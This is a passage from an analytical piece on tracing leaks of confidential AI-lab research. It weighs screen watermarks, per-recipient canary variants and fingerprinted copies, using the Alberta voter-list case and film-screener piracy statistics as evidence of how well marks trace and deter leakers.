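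Rooney won because her accusation was substantially true. The judge rejected her alternative defence, that publishing the accusation was in the public interest, particularly because she had not given Vardy a chance to respond. That ruling concerned a public accusation, but a lab should also hear a researcher's explanation before naming them as the source. Before asking for it, the lab should secure the logs and devices in case the researcher tries to destroy evidence.

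### Leaks that the lab never hears about

A lab can trace a leaked picture only if the picture surfaces, still has a readable watermark, and reaches someone at the lab who checks it. Suppose that 10 percent of leaked pictures surface, 80 percent of those have a readable watermark, and half of those reach someone who checks them. The lab would then trace 4 percent of leaked pictures. Even a decoder that could read the watermark in every picture would raise that only to 5 percent.

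Retyped text and remembered ideas don't carry the screen's watermark. A rival company or a foreign state will usually keep stolen pictures to itself, so the lab may have no image to decode. The pictures can still turn up years later if police search the recipient's computers, so a lab should keep its session logs for as long as it might want to investigate.

The owner of a marked document may not check a leaked copy for marks, even when that copy is public. In April 2026 the Centurion Project, a group that wants Alberta to leave Canada, put the names and addresses of nearly 3 million voters in a searchable online database. Elections Alberta hides fake names in every copy of the voter list it gives out. Global News reports that after a tip, investigators matched the fake names in the database to a copy that the Republican Party of Alberta had received in 2025.

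A journalist at The Line argues that Elections Alberta could have found the source after an earlier complaint by signing up and running a few searches. In its *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026), the agency replies that the law didn't allow it to open an investigation without reasonable grounds to believe an offence had occurred. A lab is freer to act on a weak tip, but somebody has to be responsible for doing so.

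### Canary variants and fingerprinted copies

Alberta's fake names are in the list itself, so they would survive retyping. A canary variant of a research document works the same way. Each recipient gets a copy with small, unique changes to its content, so a leaked copy points to the person who received it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest slightly altering training recipes, parameter settings or internal documentation, then watching for the altered versions outside the lab. They also recommend fingerprinting copies of critical data with a unique marker for each user or team. RAND places both measures at its fourth security level, one above ordinary document watermarking.

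If Samsung had given each researcher a slightly different recipe, researcher A would have copied the differences into the notebook along with everything else. But these canary variants don't protect an idea that someone explains in their own words, unless the explanation includes one of the altered details.

A match between a leaked copy and a recipient's copy is stronger evidence when the wording varies in more places. Suppose 40 people receive a document that has six places where either of two wordings would do. That allows 64 combinations, enough to give everyone a different copy. But if a thief's typing mistakes produced a random combination, it would match some recipient's copy 62 percent of the time. With 20 such places, there are about a million combinations, and the chance falls to 1 in 26,000. An excerpt containing only seven of those places would leave 128 combinations, so it would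 often be impossible to say with confidence who leaked it.

Recipients who compare their copies can find the differences and mix them. *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (2011) describes codes that will probably identify at least one member of such a group without accusing anyone innocent, if the group is no larger than the designer planned. These codes need many marked places, and a one-page recipe may not have enough.

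False details can also damage research. If a canary variant gives a learning rate of 0.00031 instead of 0.0003, a researcher might use it in an expensive training run, or spend days working out why a colleague got a different result. Researchers may also stop trusting internal documents if they learn that some numbers are wrong. A lab can avoid most of these problems by varying wording, list order or harmless invented details such as a project name. Configuration files should always contain the real settings.

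A canary variant identifies a recipient, who may not be the leaker. In court, Elections Alberta's lawyer said he didn't know whether someone from the Republican Party had handed over the list or left it on a desk. The party told the Western Standard that it had also given access to outside vendors. A fingerprint shared by a whole team has the same weakness, though it takes less work to manage than one per person.

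Tracing the list didn't make it private again. In September 2026 Alberta temporarily removed names, addresses and phone numbers from the copies it gives political parties (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta changes voter list rules, eyes new legislation after privacy breach*). The parties now get only the number of voters in each area.

### Whether marks deter people

A watermark might deter leaks by making people expect to be caught. Watermarks on film screeners provide some evidence, although they differ from on-screen marks in important ways. Andy Baio, a writer, has tracked leaks of Oscar-nominated films since 2003. He found that 89 percent of nominees leaked as screeners in 2003 and 2004, but 33 percent did in 2015, according to Techdirt's *Analysis Of Pirated Oscar Movies Shows They're Almost All Available… In HD*. By 2021 the figure was below 10 percent. *Pirating the 2011 Oscars* argues that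 watermarks and prosecutions almost certainly contributed to the decline.

But the films kept leaking in other ways. candlerblog's *Pirating the 2015 Oscars* (2015) reports that 44 percent of that year's nominees leaked in high quality from sources other than screeners and retail releases. In 2021, every nominee was available in high quality before the ceremony. According to TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed*, streaming and shorter waits between cinema and home release probably did more than protection to reduce screener leaks. Once a film is on a streaming service, pirates have little reason to want a screener.

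Watermarks, prosecutions and streaming all became more common over the same period, and there was no comparison group of unmarked screeners, so the figures can't show how much of the decline came from watermarks. Watermarks may have deterred people from leaking screeners, or pirates may have switched to better copies.

People who handle a marked copy may also feel little personal risk. In the BBC's *How the Oscars became high season for film piracy*, the founder of TorrentFreak says screeners probably leak from someone along the way rather than from the voters. A mark naming an executive does little to deter an assistant. At an AI lab, a mark should deter the account's owner more than a visitor, and it won't deter a remote intruder at all.

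A lab could test whether visible marks reduce careless sharing by giving them to 500 randomly chosen researchers, leaving another 500 without them, and counting how many in each group post pictures of protected sessions in unapproved places over three months. If 40 people without marks and 20 people with them did so, the estimated reduction would be 4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points. The lab would have to find the pictures without relying on the marks, or it would miss more of them in the unmarked group.

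The same trial couldn't measure the effect on deliberate theft. If one researcher in 1,000 leaks secrets each year, a group of 500 would produce one leak every two years on average, which is too few to compare groups.

Visible marks are easiest to justify as a guard against careless sharing. They come with the main remote-desktop products, take little effort to switch on, and remind people that the screen is confidential at the moment they might share it. Anyone who receives the picture can see the mark too. Hidden marks don't remind anyone, so they can deter people only if the lab announces that it uses them.

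A determined thief may respond to a visible mark by copying the screen by hand. This helps the lab if the target is a large codebase, because typing is much slower than photography. But a short configuration file takes only a few minutes to retype, and the copy won't include the mark that might have identified the thief. Canary variants, whose content differs slightly for each viewer, are therefore most useful for short documents.

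Visible marks can also make managers too confident. A lab that traces 4 percent of its leaks and suffers 20 in a year has a 44 percent chance of tracing none of them.
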